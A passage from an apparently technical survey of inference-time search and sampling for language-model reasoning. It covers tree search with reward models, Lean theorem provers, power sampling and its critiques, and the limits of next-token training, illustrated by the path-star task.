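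Some search methods estimate how far each score can be trusted. Two papers each propose a method called uncertainty-aware tree search, but they reach opposite results. Song and colleagues run the scorer several times with random parts of its network switched off to see how much its scores vary. In their example, the variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one. Their search re-examines promising but uncertain candidates and uses a second trained model to allocate the budget. They report higher accuracy than other search methods on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with several base models and scorers.

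They also prove that accounting for uncertainty makes the loss grow more slowly than the number of steps. But the proof assumes that the scores are right on average, which rules out a scorer that consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake. The bound is also loose. With 20 steps, ε = 10%, and one scoring run at step 1, two at step 2 and so on, it allows a loss of about 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

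*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* instead trained a separate network to predict when the process reward model would be wrong, and sampled more steps where this network predicted errors. The predictor worked well on held-out examples similar to its training data. In an actual search, however, the method only matched ordinary beam search on instruction-tuned models. On reasoning models it lowered accuracy, and the drop grew with the budget. This is probably because search leads to text that is unfamiliar to both networks, so the predictor fails in the same places as the reward model.

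Scoring errors are not the only reason for such declines. Ugadiarov and colleagues found one in the way the search distributes its visits. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, on grade-school problems, trained a value network on its solutions and ran an AlphaZero-style search. Then they changed only the rules for selecting steps:

| Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | With sequential halving |
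|---|---|---|
| 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |

In problems that the first version got wrong, a few steps had received most of the visits. The search chose its next step largely by visit count, so steps favoured early tended to win regardless of quality. The new version uses sequential halving, which guarantees each candidate a share of the simulations. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, it runs one simulation for each candidate and drops the worse half, runs two for each of the remaining four and drops half again, then runs four for each of the last two. The new version also added random noise to the choice of initial candidates, but removing sequential halving hurt accuracy much more than removing the noise did.

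### Evidence in favour of tree search

In one comparison from the same experiments, tree search clearly beat best-of-n. On the grade-school problems, best-of-32 with the same value network as its scorer solved 53.4% using about 3,500 tokens per problem, while the AlphaZero-style search solved more with 2,000 or fewer. The gap was much wider in the Game of 24, where best-of-32 solved 54.1% with 2,500 tokens and the small tree searches averaged 74.4% with 200 to 2,000. The game suits tree search because a solution has only three steps and a bad first step ruins it. The value network was also trained on the same kind of puzzle, whereas Cinquin and colleagues' scorer was applied to many unfamiliar problem sets.

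Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search routinely improves on greedy decoding by 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming. But greedy decoding produces only one answer, so this comparison does not separate the effect of the tree from the effect of extra samples.

In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared Monte Carlo tree search with beam search, using the same 7-billion-parameter process reward model for both. On MATH-500, Monte Carlo tree search solved 75.3% of problems with Llama-3.1-8B and 88.3% with Qwen2.5-14B, while beam search solved 72.9% and 87.1%. On a set of only 40 competition problems from 2023, Monte Carlo tree search solved two more problems than beam search with each model, a lead of five percentage points. The accuracy comparison did not include best-of-n.

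Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search runs rollouts one at a time, because each selection depends on the earlier results. To run several at once, Kim and colleagues count a rollout as a visit as soon as it starts. In the earlier selection example, when the first worker takes step 2, that step's visit count immediately rises from 2 to 3, which lowers its selection score from 1.000 to 0.909. A second worker then selects step 1, which scores 0.925, instead of step 2.

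Their system also stops a search once every leaf is below the acceptable rating. It rates a solution by the product of its step scores, each of which is at most 1, so further steps cannot raise a leaf's rating. This strict rule applied to only about 5% of MATH-500 searches, so they relaxed it by ignoring branches with a poor first step. The main benefit of the full system was speed. It solved 74.8% and 87.6% of the MATH-500 problems, slightly fewer than the ordinary search.

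Another way to save computation is to vary the number of branches. Huang, Lyu and colleagues measure how similar the candidate steps at a node are. If they are nearly the same, the search keeps only the highest-rated ones and samples fewer continuations from each. If they differ, it keeps the full number. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, with the model's own confidence as the score, the results were:

| Search | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
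|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 86.7% | 10,050 |
| Beam search, adaptive branching | 85.0% | 7,520 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 88.0% | 134,470 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, adaptive branching | 89.0% | 14,120 |

The 90% saving in the last row is relative to the ordinary version of that search, which used 13 times as many tokens as beam search for a gain of only 1.3 points. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, adaptive branching reduced the tokens for Monte Carlo tree search by only 31%, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%. Similarity of wording is also an imperfect guide, since two steps that differ in a single digit can lead to different answers.

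In theory, beam search can have an advantage over best-of-n and best-of-majority even without a process reward model, because it can concentrate its samples on promising beginnings. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this result for a version that estimates token probabilities from sampled continuations, uses them to choose between partial answers, and applies a reward model only to complete answers.

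### Formal proof, the favourable case

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. A theorem starts as a goal, and the prover gives commands called tactics, each of which changes the goal or breaks it into simpler ones. Lean runs each tactic and returns either an error or the exact list of goals that remain, so invalid steps never enter the tree. A proof is complete when no goals remain, which Lean can check without a reward model.

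Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses this feedback in a search modelled on AlphaZero. Nodes are proof states and edges are tactics. One network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes the method in detail because the small open prover it presents follows it closely.

The tree differs from an ordinary one because some tactics create several goals that all need a proof. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step. The search can work on each goal separately, but it must prove both. In NanoProof, the network estimates the depth of the remaining proof. If one goal seems to need three more levels and the other seven, the estimate for the whole proof is eight, counting the induction itself. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaProof gives priority to the goal that looks hardest,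 since the longest branch determines when the proof is finished. Giving it priority also avoids wasting effort on an easy goal when the hard one may have no proof.

Exact states make repetition easier to detect. NanoProof discards a tactic if it leads back to a goal that appeared earlier on the same path, even if the goal's variables have been renamed. In one run, this removed 18% of the otherwise valid tactics. The network still suggested the same tactic more than once at 32% of nodes, which left fewer distinct options. Limiting how many suggestions could begin with the same token raised the success rate by 2.0 percentage points when the search had only 16 simulations.

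Even with a proof assistant, the network can misjudge which goals are promising, which wastes time but cannot make a false proof pass. The search also cannot use a tactic that the network never suggests, so AlphaProof and NanoProof sample new tactics at nodes they have already expanded, in case the first samples missed a useful one. Kripner and Straka found that the interface through which they ran Lean accepted some invalid proofs, so they exported every finished proof and checked it again as ordinary Lean code.

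Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of that year's six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

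That result depended on training as well as search. AlphaProof had trained on millions of formal problems in the weeks before the contest, learning from every proof it found. During the contest, it also generated variations of each problem, proved those and continued training on them until it could solve the original. The published result does not show how well the same search would have done with a fixed network.

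### Provers that write whole proofs

A language model can also write a complete Lean proof and have Lean check it at the end. This is best-of-n with an exact checker, and it needs no special search software. The model has to keep track of the remaining goals itself because Lean doesn't report them after every tactic.

Whole-proof systems have nevertheless done very well. Kripner and Straka list published results on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate problems. BFS-Prover and its successor use best-first search without splitting the goals, while Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover write whole proofs:

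| Prover | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Monte Carlo tree search, goals split | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | best-first search | 73.0% |
| BFS-Prover-V2 (32 billion parameters) | best-first search | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | whole proofs | 88.1% |
| Seed-Prover | whole proofs, with feedback from Lean | 99.6% |

The table compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of search. NanoProof was trained from scratch with a small compute budget. BFS-Prover started from a large language model whose original training alone used about a thousand times as much compute as the entire NanoProof project. The provers also had different numbers of attempts. Among provers that split goals in the same way, NanoProof did better than two earlier systems, using roughly 90 times less compute than HyperTree Proof Search and 7 times less than ABEL. Kripner and Straka consider it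 an open question whether tree search with small models can compete with large general models at equal compute.

It is also unclear which kind of tree search works best. BFS-Prover argues that with a strong pretrained model and no trained value estimate, simple best-first search can outperform Monte Carlo tree search. Best-first search did very badly in Cinquin and colleagues' test, but there a process reward model had to judge informal steps. BFS-Prover searches over proof steps in Lean, so every step in its tree is at least valid.

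By early 2026, the leading provers were agents that wrote full proofs and revised them using Lean's error messages, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). Revision gives them some of the benefit of tree search, because Lean shows where a proof fails and the model can keep the steps before that point. Repeated attempts also helped. Hilbert, then the best open-source system on a benchmark of problems from the Putnam university competition, solved about 46% with one attempt and 70% with 1,840.

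Some leading systems are known to use tree search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Harmonic's Aristotle as a combination of Monte Carlo tree search, a fine-tuned model and informal reasoning. Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad and has since formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The paper also covers three other strong systems but does not attribute tree search to them. Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to call tools as it works, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

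Newer designs let language models direct the tree search. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), one agent reviews the partial proofs and proposes the next overall strategy, and a second agent tries to carry it out. The first agent's judgement replaces the numerical selection score, and an edge can be a whole proof strategy instead of a single tactic. The tree is meant to stop an agent from getting stuck on its first idea, which can happen when it keeps revising a single proof.

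## Sampling likelier sequences without any scorer

Without a proof assistant or a suitable reward model, a search can still use the base model's own probabilities as scores, assuming that correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones. Power sampling does this without further training. In its first tests, it brought small models close to the accuracy they reach with reinforcement learning, but later work disputes the reason for these gains and has found cases where the method makes results worse.

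### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete answer to a power α > 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1:

π_α(y) = π(y)^α / Z_α

With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows, the probability concentrates on the single most likely answer. The distribution proportional to π(y)^α is the usual target distribution with score(y) = π(y)^(α−1).

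In the two-step example, the power distribution with α = 4 is very different from sampling each token at temperature 1/4:

| Answer | Correct | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | no | 0.24 | 0.511 | 0.149 |
| A2 | yes | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.047 |
| A3 | no | 0.18 | 0.162 | 0.047 |
| B1 | yes | 0.36 | 0.165 | 0.756 |
| B2 | no | 0.04 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

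Sampling at low temperature starts with B with probability 0.165, while sampling from the power distribution does so with probability 0.756. The success rate is 54% for plain sampling, 33% at temperature 1/4 and 80% under the power distribution.

A single factor accounts for the difference. The power distribution's probability for a next step a after the text s is a sum over every way of finishing the answer. Each term splits into π(s)^α, π(a | s)^α and π(rest | s, a)^α. The first part is the same for every candidate step and cancels, which leaves

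π_α(a | s) ∝ π(a | s)^α · ζ(s, a), where ζ(s, a) = Σ π(rest | s, a)^α

Sampling at temperature 1/α keeps the first factor and drops ζ. In the example, ζ is 0.4⁴ + 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0418 for A and 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ = 0.6562 for B. Multiplying these by the first factors, 0.6⁴ and 0.4⁴, gives 0.0054 and 0.0168, so B gets 75.6% of the total. ζ is large when one continuation is nearly certain and small when the probability is split among many. Power sampling is therefore a form of lookahead. Like an exact value, ζ is infeasible to compute for long answers. At the last token nothing follows, so ζ is 1 and power sampling gives the same probabilities as sampling at temperature 1/α.

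### Three samplers

Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which keeps one text and repeatedly proposes changes to it. With their settings, it works as follows:

1. The model extends the text by a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. The method picks a random position anywhere in the text, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The new text y′ replaces the old text y with probability min(1, [π(y′)/π(y)]^α · q(y | y′)/q(y′ | y)), where q is the probability of proposing one text from the other.
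4. After ten proposals, the method moves on to the next block.

The unknown constant Z_α cancels in the ratio, so the method only needs probabilities that the model can compute. The second ratio corrects for the model proposing some texts more often than others. In the two-step example, the method always accepts a change from A1 to B1 but accepts the reverse change only 6% of the time. With enough proposals, the output follows the power distribution.

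However, if the method treats the whole answer as one block, a run that starts at A needs about 12 proposals on average to reach B, because half of the proposals keep the first step and only 16% of the others start with B. The computation also grows with the square of the answer's length, because each proposal rewrites half of the text on average. For answers of 679 tokens, the average in Karan and Du's mathematics test, the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as direct generation.

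*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing factor, ζ(s, a), directly. Since π^α = π · π^(α−1), ζ(s, a) is the average of π(rest | s, a)^(α−1) over rollouts from the base model. At each step, the method takes the eight most likely candidates, draws eight rollouts from each, and chooses among the candidates using the estimated factors. It can cut the rollouts short to save time.

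Each estimate of ζ is right on average, but the probabilities are ratios of these estimates, which introduces a bias proportional to 1/M for M rollouts. Ji and colleagues reduce it with the jackknife, which repeats the calculation with each rollout left out in turn and uses the differences to cancel the main part of the bias, leaving a bias proportional to 1/M². Without this correction, accuracy fell by an average of 4.3%.

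Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use a particle method with 64 partial answers. Each particle draws its next token at temperature 1/α, and its weight is then multiplied by

Σᵥ π(v | s)^α

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens v. This factor depends only on the text so far, not on the token drawn. It is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the next token and small when it is unsure. In the two-step example, about 84% of the particles go to A, but at the second step each particle at B gets 15.7 times the weight of one at A, which restores B's share to 75.6%. Azizi and colleagues proved that, among all proposals that don't look ahead, temperature 1/α makes the weights vary least.

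Weights can still become very uneven over a long answer, so the method raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. On MATH500, this increased accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Turning off resampling reduced accuracy to 72.6%.

### Accuracy and cost

The three papers compare their methods with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct final answers. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO trained on mathematics only. Times are relative to plain sampling and are for MATH500, except for the rollout estimate, for which Ji and colleagues reported a general range.

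| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 1 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 74.8% | 57.3% | 18.2 |
| Rollout estimate | 75.8% | 60.4% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Power-SMC | 76.1% | 64.0% | 1.5 |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 78.9% | 59.1% | |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | |

The samplers come within four points of the GRPO-trained model in mathematics and beat it in programming, which it was not trained on. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, gives 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Metropolis–Hastings gains on MATH500. A vote over 16 answers does better than all three samplers there, although it only works when answers are easy to compare.

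Some of the larger reported leads over GRPO are less impressive than they look. With Phi-3.5-mini, Karan and Du's sampler scored 73.2% on HumanEval and GRPO scored 13.4%, but GRPO had made that model worse than plain sampling, which scored 21.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues report 78.1% for Power-SMC and 56.1% for GRPO. That GRPO figure matches Karan and Du's, but plain sampling scored 32.9% in Karan and Du's test and 64.0% in Azizi and colleagues', so the two evaluations evidently differ too much for a direct comparison.

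The times also measure how long a user waits, not total computation. Metropolis–Hastings must finish each proposal before starting the next. Power-SMC runs its 64 particles in parallel, so it returns an answer quickly but generates far more text. It suits a user with spare GPU capacity better than a service already handling many requests at once.

All three samplers preserve more variety than reinforcement learning does. In Azizi and colleagues' test on MATH500, pass@16 was about 98% for both Power-SMC and Metropolis–Hastings and about 90% for GRPO. Each of the 16 answers came from a separate run of the sampler.

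### Evidence that the samplers miss their target

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that none of the three samplers gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and that all three simply search for likely text.

Their argument is based on how widely the probabilities of long texts vary. The log-probabilities of two versions of a block can differ by tens of nats, so Metropolis–Hastings accepts or rejects almost entirely according to which text is likelier. In the tests shown, as α increased, the process behaved more like a simple climb towards higher probability and then got stuck. Rollouts have a similar problem. If two of them differ by 10 nats, then at α = 4 the likelier one contributes e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as much to the estimate of ζ, so the average depends almost entirely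 on the likeliest rollout.

Talwar and colleagues found that Power-SMC's effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, all the particles descended from only six beginnings. In Azizi and colleagues' own figures, the 64 particles had about 14 distinct ancestors after a typical resampling. On one MATH500 question, Power-SMC's answers also had nearly the same probability whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, although the target distribution changes a lot between these values.

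A small effective sample size does not prove that the one returned answer is badly chosen. Talwar and colleagues therefore also tested whether a much simpler search would do as well. Their best-of-n with resampling writes 16 answers at low temperature. Every 64 tokens it keeps the four with the highest probability so far and copies them to make 16 again. It makes no attempt to sample from the power distribution. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent:

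| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-n, highest average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-n with resampling | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

The simple search came within one point of Power-SMC on every model. On the science questions of GPQA, however, it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower on all three models. With 198 questions, a single run's score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The difference is therefore weak evidence, but it does not support the claim that the two methods are equivalent.

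The last row tests the target itself. Power-RLOO fine-tunes a copy of the model, π_θ, to match the power distribution, so that no sampler is needed afterwards. It minimises the average of

ln π_θ(y) − α · ln π(y)

over the copy's own answers. This average equals KL(π_θ ‖ π_α) − ln Z_α, so a lower value means a smaller divergence from the target. (RLOO is a form of reinforcement learning that judges each answer against the average of the others in its batch.) The copy starts out sampling at temperature 1/α, so it only has to learn the missing factor ζ. Unlike Power-SMC, it responded to α as expected, giving likelier answers as α increased. But since nobody knows Z_α, the loss can show that one version is closer to the target than another, not how far either still has to go.

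Tracking the target more closely brought uneven gains. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO was the best method on both benchmarks, with 41.0% accuracy on GPQA compared with 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. On Phi-3.5-mini it did worse than Power-SMC in mathematics, and on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B it collapsed into answers that were much too short. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the benefit of power sampling comes from selecting likely sequences, and that the power distribution is a useful target only when the model is already well suited to the task.

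The study gives good reason to doubt that the samplers reach their target. But it used only three models of at most about 7 billion parameters, two benchmarks and answers of at most 1,564 tokens, so it doesn't settle how the samplers would behave with stronger models or longer reasoning.

### Why short answers win

The collapse follows from the definition of the power distribution. If every token has probability 0.9, a particular 100-token answer is about 13,000 times less likely than a particular 10-token one. Under the base model, the sheer number of long answers makes up for this. At α = 4, the gap grows to a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁶, which their number may no longer offset. Selecting by total log-probability has the same bias toward short answers. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, ordinary best-of-n scored 62.6% with the total and 67.2% with the average per token.

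A flaw in Karan and Du's implementation adds to the problem. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that when the current answer has already ended, each rewrite runs only to that answer's present length, so it can shorten the answer but never lengthen it. In their example, the model writes up to two tokens and is equally likely to stop or go on at each position. With α = 2, two-token texts have a third of the target's probability, but the flawed version eventually returns only one-token texts. Letting every rewrite run to a fixed maximum length removes this error, but the target distribution still favors short answers. Neither effect was visible on average in Karan and Du's tests, where answers averaged 679 tokens with power sampling and 600 with plain sampling.

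Azizi's group has also trained a model towards the power distribution, with better results than Power-RLOO had on a base model. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle sampler to produce the training answers and corrects the sampler's weights so that answers gain no advantage by ending early. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one answer from the trained model kept 94% of the gain on MATH500 that sampling with 16 candidates had given the original. But the trained models were much less sharp than the target, which had an exponent of 4. They behaved like the original model with an exponent between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on the training settings. This agrees with Talwar and colleagues' point that a method can raise accuracy without reaching the power distribution.

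### Better samplers

Several later variants improve the sampler and report gains, mostly by concentrating computation where the model has a real choice. This suggests that poor sampling does hurt results. A reasoning text usually contains a few important decisions, such as which proof technique to use, followed by long stretches that carry them out, so cutting it at a random position and regenerating the rest mostly rewrites details.

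Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Cutting at Decision Points*, keep Karan and Du's algorithm but prefer to cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen sharply. To test this signal, they had the model finish the same solutions many times from different cuts. After cuts at the sharpest rises, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% after cuts where uncertainty barely changed. They also proved that in an idealised tree of equally good options, the number of proposals needed grows with the number of decisions. With random cuts, the number is at least proportional to T/b, where T is the length and b is the position of the first decision. If the first decision comes at token 10 of 1,000, random cuts need on the order of 100 proposals.

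Zhou and colleagues ran the new version and their own implementations of the three earlier samplers on five models and four benchmarks. The new version beat random cuts in all 20 combinations, in some cases by only 0.1 points. The ranking of the earlier samplers varied. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Metropolis–Hastings scored 73.1%, the rollout estimate 78.2% and Power-SMC 78.9%, but on HumanEval the rollout estimate and Power-SMC scored lower than low-temperature sampling.

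In the comparison most relevant to Talwar and colleagues' argument, low-temperature best-of-n was given at least as many tokens as the new sampler used and selected answers by average log-probability. The new sampler scored higher in five of six tests, so choosing the likeliest of several finished answers doesn't account for the whole gain, though the comparison didn't include best-of-n with resampling.

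*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses uncertainty, but mainly for speed. Its method skips every block where the model is confident throughout, and it skipped 57% of blocks on HumanEval. It ran up to 12.6 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings with similar accuracy. It leaves out a correction for its uneven choice of positions, so it samples from the power distribution only approximately. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) is a particle variant that aims to keep the particles more diverse.

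Theodoropoulos and colleagues run several Metropolis–Hastings processes at once, each with a different α. Those with a low α explore widely, and neighbouring processes can swap texts. The method always accepts a swap that gives the likelier text to the process with the higher α. It accepts other swaps with a probability that falls as the difference in likelihood grows. A promising text found by a low-α process can therefore reach the process with the highest α.

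Their tests used newer models, on which the earlier samplers were unreliable. With Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, plain sampling scored 72.7%, Metropolis–Hastings 73.3% and Power-SMC 65.0%. The new method scored 78.3%, and GRPO 74.0%. The same processes without swaps scored 76.7%, so most of the gain over plain sampling did not depend on swapping. On MATH500, swapping raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0%.

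### When the likeliest answer is wrong

All of these methods assume that likelier answers are more often correct. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) makes this assumption explicit in its theoretical framework for sharpening, which it defines as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a higher self-reward. The self-reward measures the model's own certainty, for example by the log-probability ln π(y). Greedy decoding, low temperature and beam search are rough versions of sharpening. The paper notes that certainty is not guaranteed to go with quality, but takes earlier successes in training models on their own outputs as strong evidence that it often does. On this view, a model may already contain the knowledge it needs, and the difficulty is finding the answers it is most certain about.

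Measurements on standard benchmarks mostly support the assumption that likelier answers are more often correct. Karan and Du found that answers from models trained with GRPO, which are more accurate, lie where the base model's probability is highest. Guo and colleagues found that the model's total uncertainty over an answer tends to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. But these are averages, and a sampler without a scorer cannot detect the questions where the assumption fails. An extreme case was the exact search for likely translations, which often returned an empty string.

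A model's most likely single answer can be wrong even if the model reaches the correct result more often than any wrong one. Suppose a model can derive the correct result in three ways, each with probability 10%, and one wrong result in only one way, with probability 15%. The other 55% is spread thinly over thousands of answers. At α = 4, the probability of the correct result rises from 30% to 37%, but that of the wrong one rises from 15% to 63%. A single sampled answer is then right more often, but a vote over many samples goes from almost always right to almost always wrong.

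In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) replaced the eight base-model samples in a vote with samples sharpened at α = 4, using three models and three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In the setting they examined in detail, the probability of a correct answer typically rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more. A higher pass@k therefore does not show that sharpened samples are suitable for voting.

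They also found that the same α has very different effects on different questions. For α close to 1, the KL divergence from the base model is about

(α − 1)² / 2 × the variance of ln π(y)

If the log-probabilities of the answers to one question are spread four times as widely as those to another, the same small increase in α moves the first question's distribution 16 times as far. The same value of α can therefore barely change the distribution for some questions and put almost all the probability on a single answer for others.

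Their alternative replaces each answer's probability with its rank among the answers to the same question. The weight rises with rank but levels off near the top, so one very likely answer cannot outweigh all the others. The weights are applied to ordinary samples from the base model, so the vote needs no extra generation. This weighting reversed the losses and did better than an ordinary vote.

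## Training a model to give the searched answer directly

Search uses extra computation on every question. Developers can instead do the extra computation once, during training, by teaching a model to directly generate the answers that a search would have selected. This is possible in principle because next-token probabilities can represent the result of any search. In practice, it is limited by how much the model can work out before each token and by what training teaches it.

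### Next-token probabilities can represent any search

Any distribution over whole answers is a product of next-token probabilities, so a model that had learned these probabilities for a search's target distribution could sample from it without searching.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, worked out the conversion. An energy-based model gives each whole answer one score, R(y), and makes its probability proportional to exp(R(y)). The target distribution for graded answers has this form, with R(y) = ln π(y) + r(y)/β. Suppose R is a sum of local scores ℓ(s, a), one for each token a added to a text s. A grade that exists only for complete answers goes into the last local score. The equivalent next-token model then scores each token by

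q(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) + W(s, a), where W(s) = ln Σₐ exp(q(s, a))

and W is zero once the answer has ended. The term W(s, a) adds up everything that could follow the token, which is how a next-token model can look ahead. For graded answers, W is the logarithm of the value that guides each step in the ideal step-by-step method.

In the two-step example, suppose correct answers have grade 1, wrong ones have grade 0, and 1/β is 2. Then W(A) is 1.07 and W(B) is 1.91. Adding the logarithm of each base probability (0.6 for A and 0.4 for B) gives scores of 0.56 for A and 0.99 for B. A next-token model with these scores starts with B 61% of the time, exactly as often as the target does.

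Computing W explicitly is infeasible for long answers, because the work grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length. The reverse conversion, from next-token scores to a whole-answer score, only takes work proportional to vocabulary size times length. A model trained on examples from the target doesn't have to compute W at all. Blondel and colleagues proved that ordinary next-token training and energy-based training have the same best solution if both kinds of model can represent any function. In tests with models small enough for exact calculation, the two methods reached the same loss.

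They also showed that if every next-token score is within ε of its correct value, the KL divergence from the target is at most 2Tε nats for answers of up to T tokens. For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 2 nats.

One way to convert search into direct prediction is to train the model with KL-regularised reinforcement learning, whose ideal result is the target distribution. Du and colleagues described such a conversion in 2023 as compiling slow, deliberate thought into a fast habit.

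### Why one pass may not be enough

A network of fixed size does a limited amount of computation before it chooses a token, and computing the right probability for the first token can take far more. Suppose an answer sets each of 100 variables to true or false, and is correct if it satisfies a given logical formula. If all correct answers are equally likely under the target distribution, the right probability of "true" for the first variable is the share of satisfying assignments in which that variable is true. A model that always computed such probabilities correctly could write a solution in 100 tokens without trying alternatives.

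Finding an assignment that satisfies a logical formula is NP-complete, which means a fast general method for it would also solve a huge class of other hard problems quickly. Nobody knows such a method, so a network of practical size is unlikely to produce the right probabilities for every large formula. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the next-token score has to include the value of all possible futures, and that the network must compute it from the preceding text alone.

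Written reasoning relaxes this limit, because each extra token gives the model another forward pass and a place to store intermediate results. The model then searches within the text it writes, which again takes time on every question.

### A plan that next-token training fails to learn

Even when the right probabilities are easy to compute, a model may not learn them in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task to show this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The task uses a path-star graph, which has a central node with several arms of equal length. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the centre and the node at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to that end. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the end, because each node has only one predecessor.

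During training, the model predicts each node from the correct earlier nodes, which is called teacher forcing. For every node after the first, it can look up which connection leaves the previous one. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The shortcut fits most of the answer without planning, so the first node provides the only remaining training signal for the backward search. That signal is weak because the model gets the first node right only if it gets every step of the search right.

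The researchers trained small transformers, GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 graphs. All the models fitted the training set perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking an arm at random, which is right 20% of the time with five arms. When given a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end. Training on reversed paths, which start at the target node, greatly improved accuracy. Replacing the visible part of the answer with uninformative tokens, which removes the shortcut, also worked, but only on some of the easier graphs.

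Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from the familiar concern that small errors accumulate during generation. With a 1% error rate per token, a 200-token answer contains a mistake 87% of the time, but a search that checks and backtracks could repair it. They argue that such a search can't recover the right answer if the model never learned the right first step.

Sampling several answers and checking them would usually solve the path-star task, even when training on it has failed completely. The task is to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given node at the end of one of its arms. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, notes that a model that fails on the task learns to spread its probability evenly over the possible first nodes. With five arms, 16 samples would therefore include the correct path 97% of the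 time, and a path is easy to check.

Frydenlund also disputes the general claim about next-token prediction, because several small changes made the task learnable with otherwise standard training. One is to hide or randomly replace some of the earlier answer tokens. If the model can't see the previous node, it has to trace two or more connections, which is practice for the complete backward search. Frydenlund argues that the task is hard because its usual form doesn't include easier subtasks like this. However, the changes worked less well as graphs grew, and the largest graphs tested had only five arms or paths of 15 nodes.

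Blondel and colleagues similarly argue that the next-token objective has the right solution, so a failure must come from optimisation during training or from the network's limited capacity. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the path-star failure to optimisation. This supports next-token prediction as a way to represent answers, but it does little to help a developer whose training run has settled on the shortcut.

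### How far ahead models plan internally

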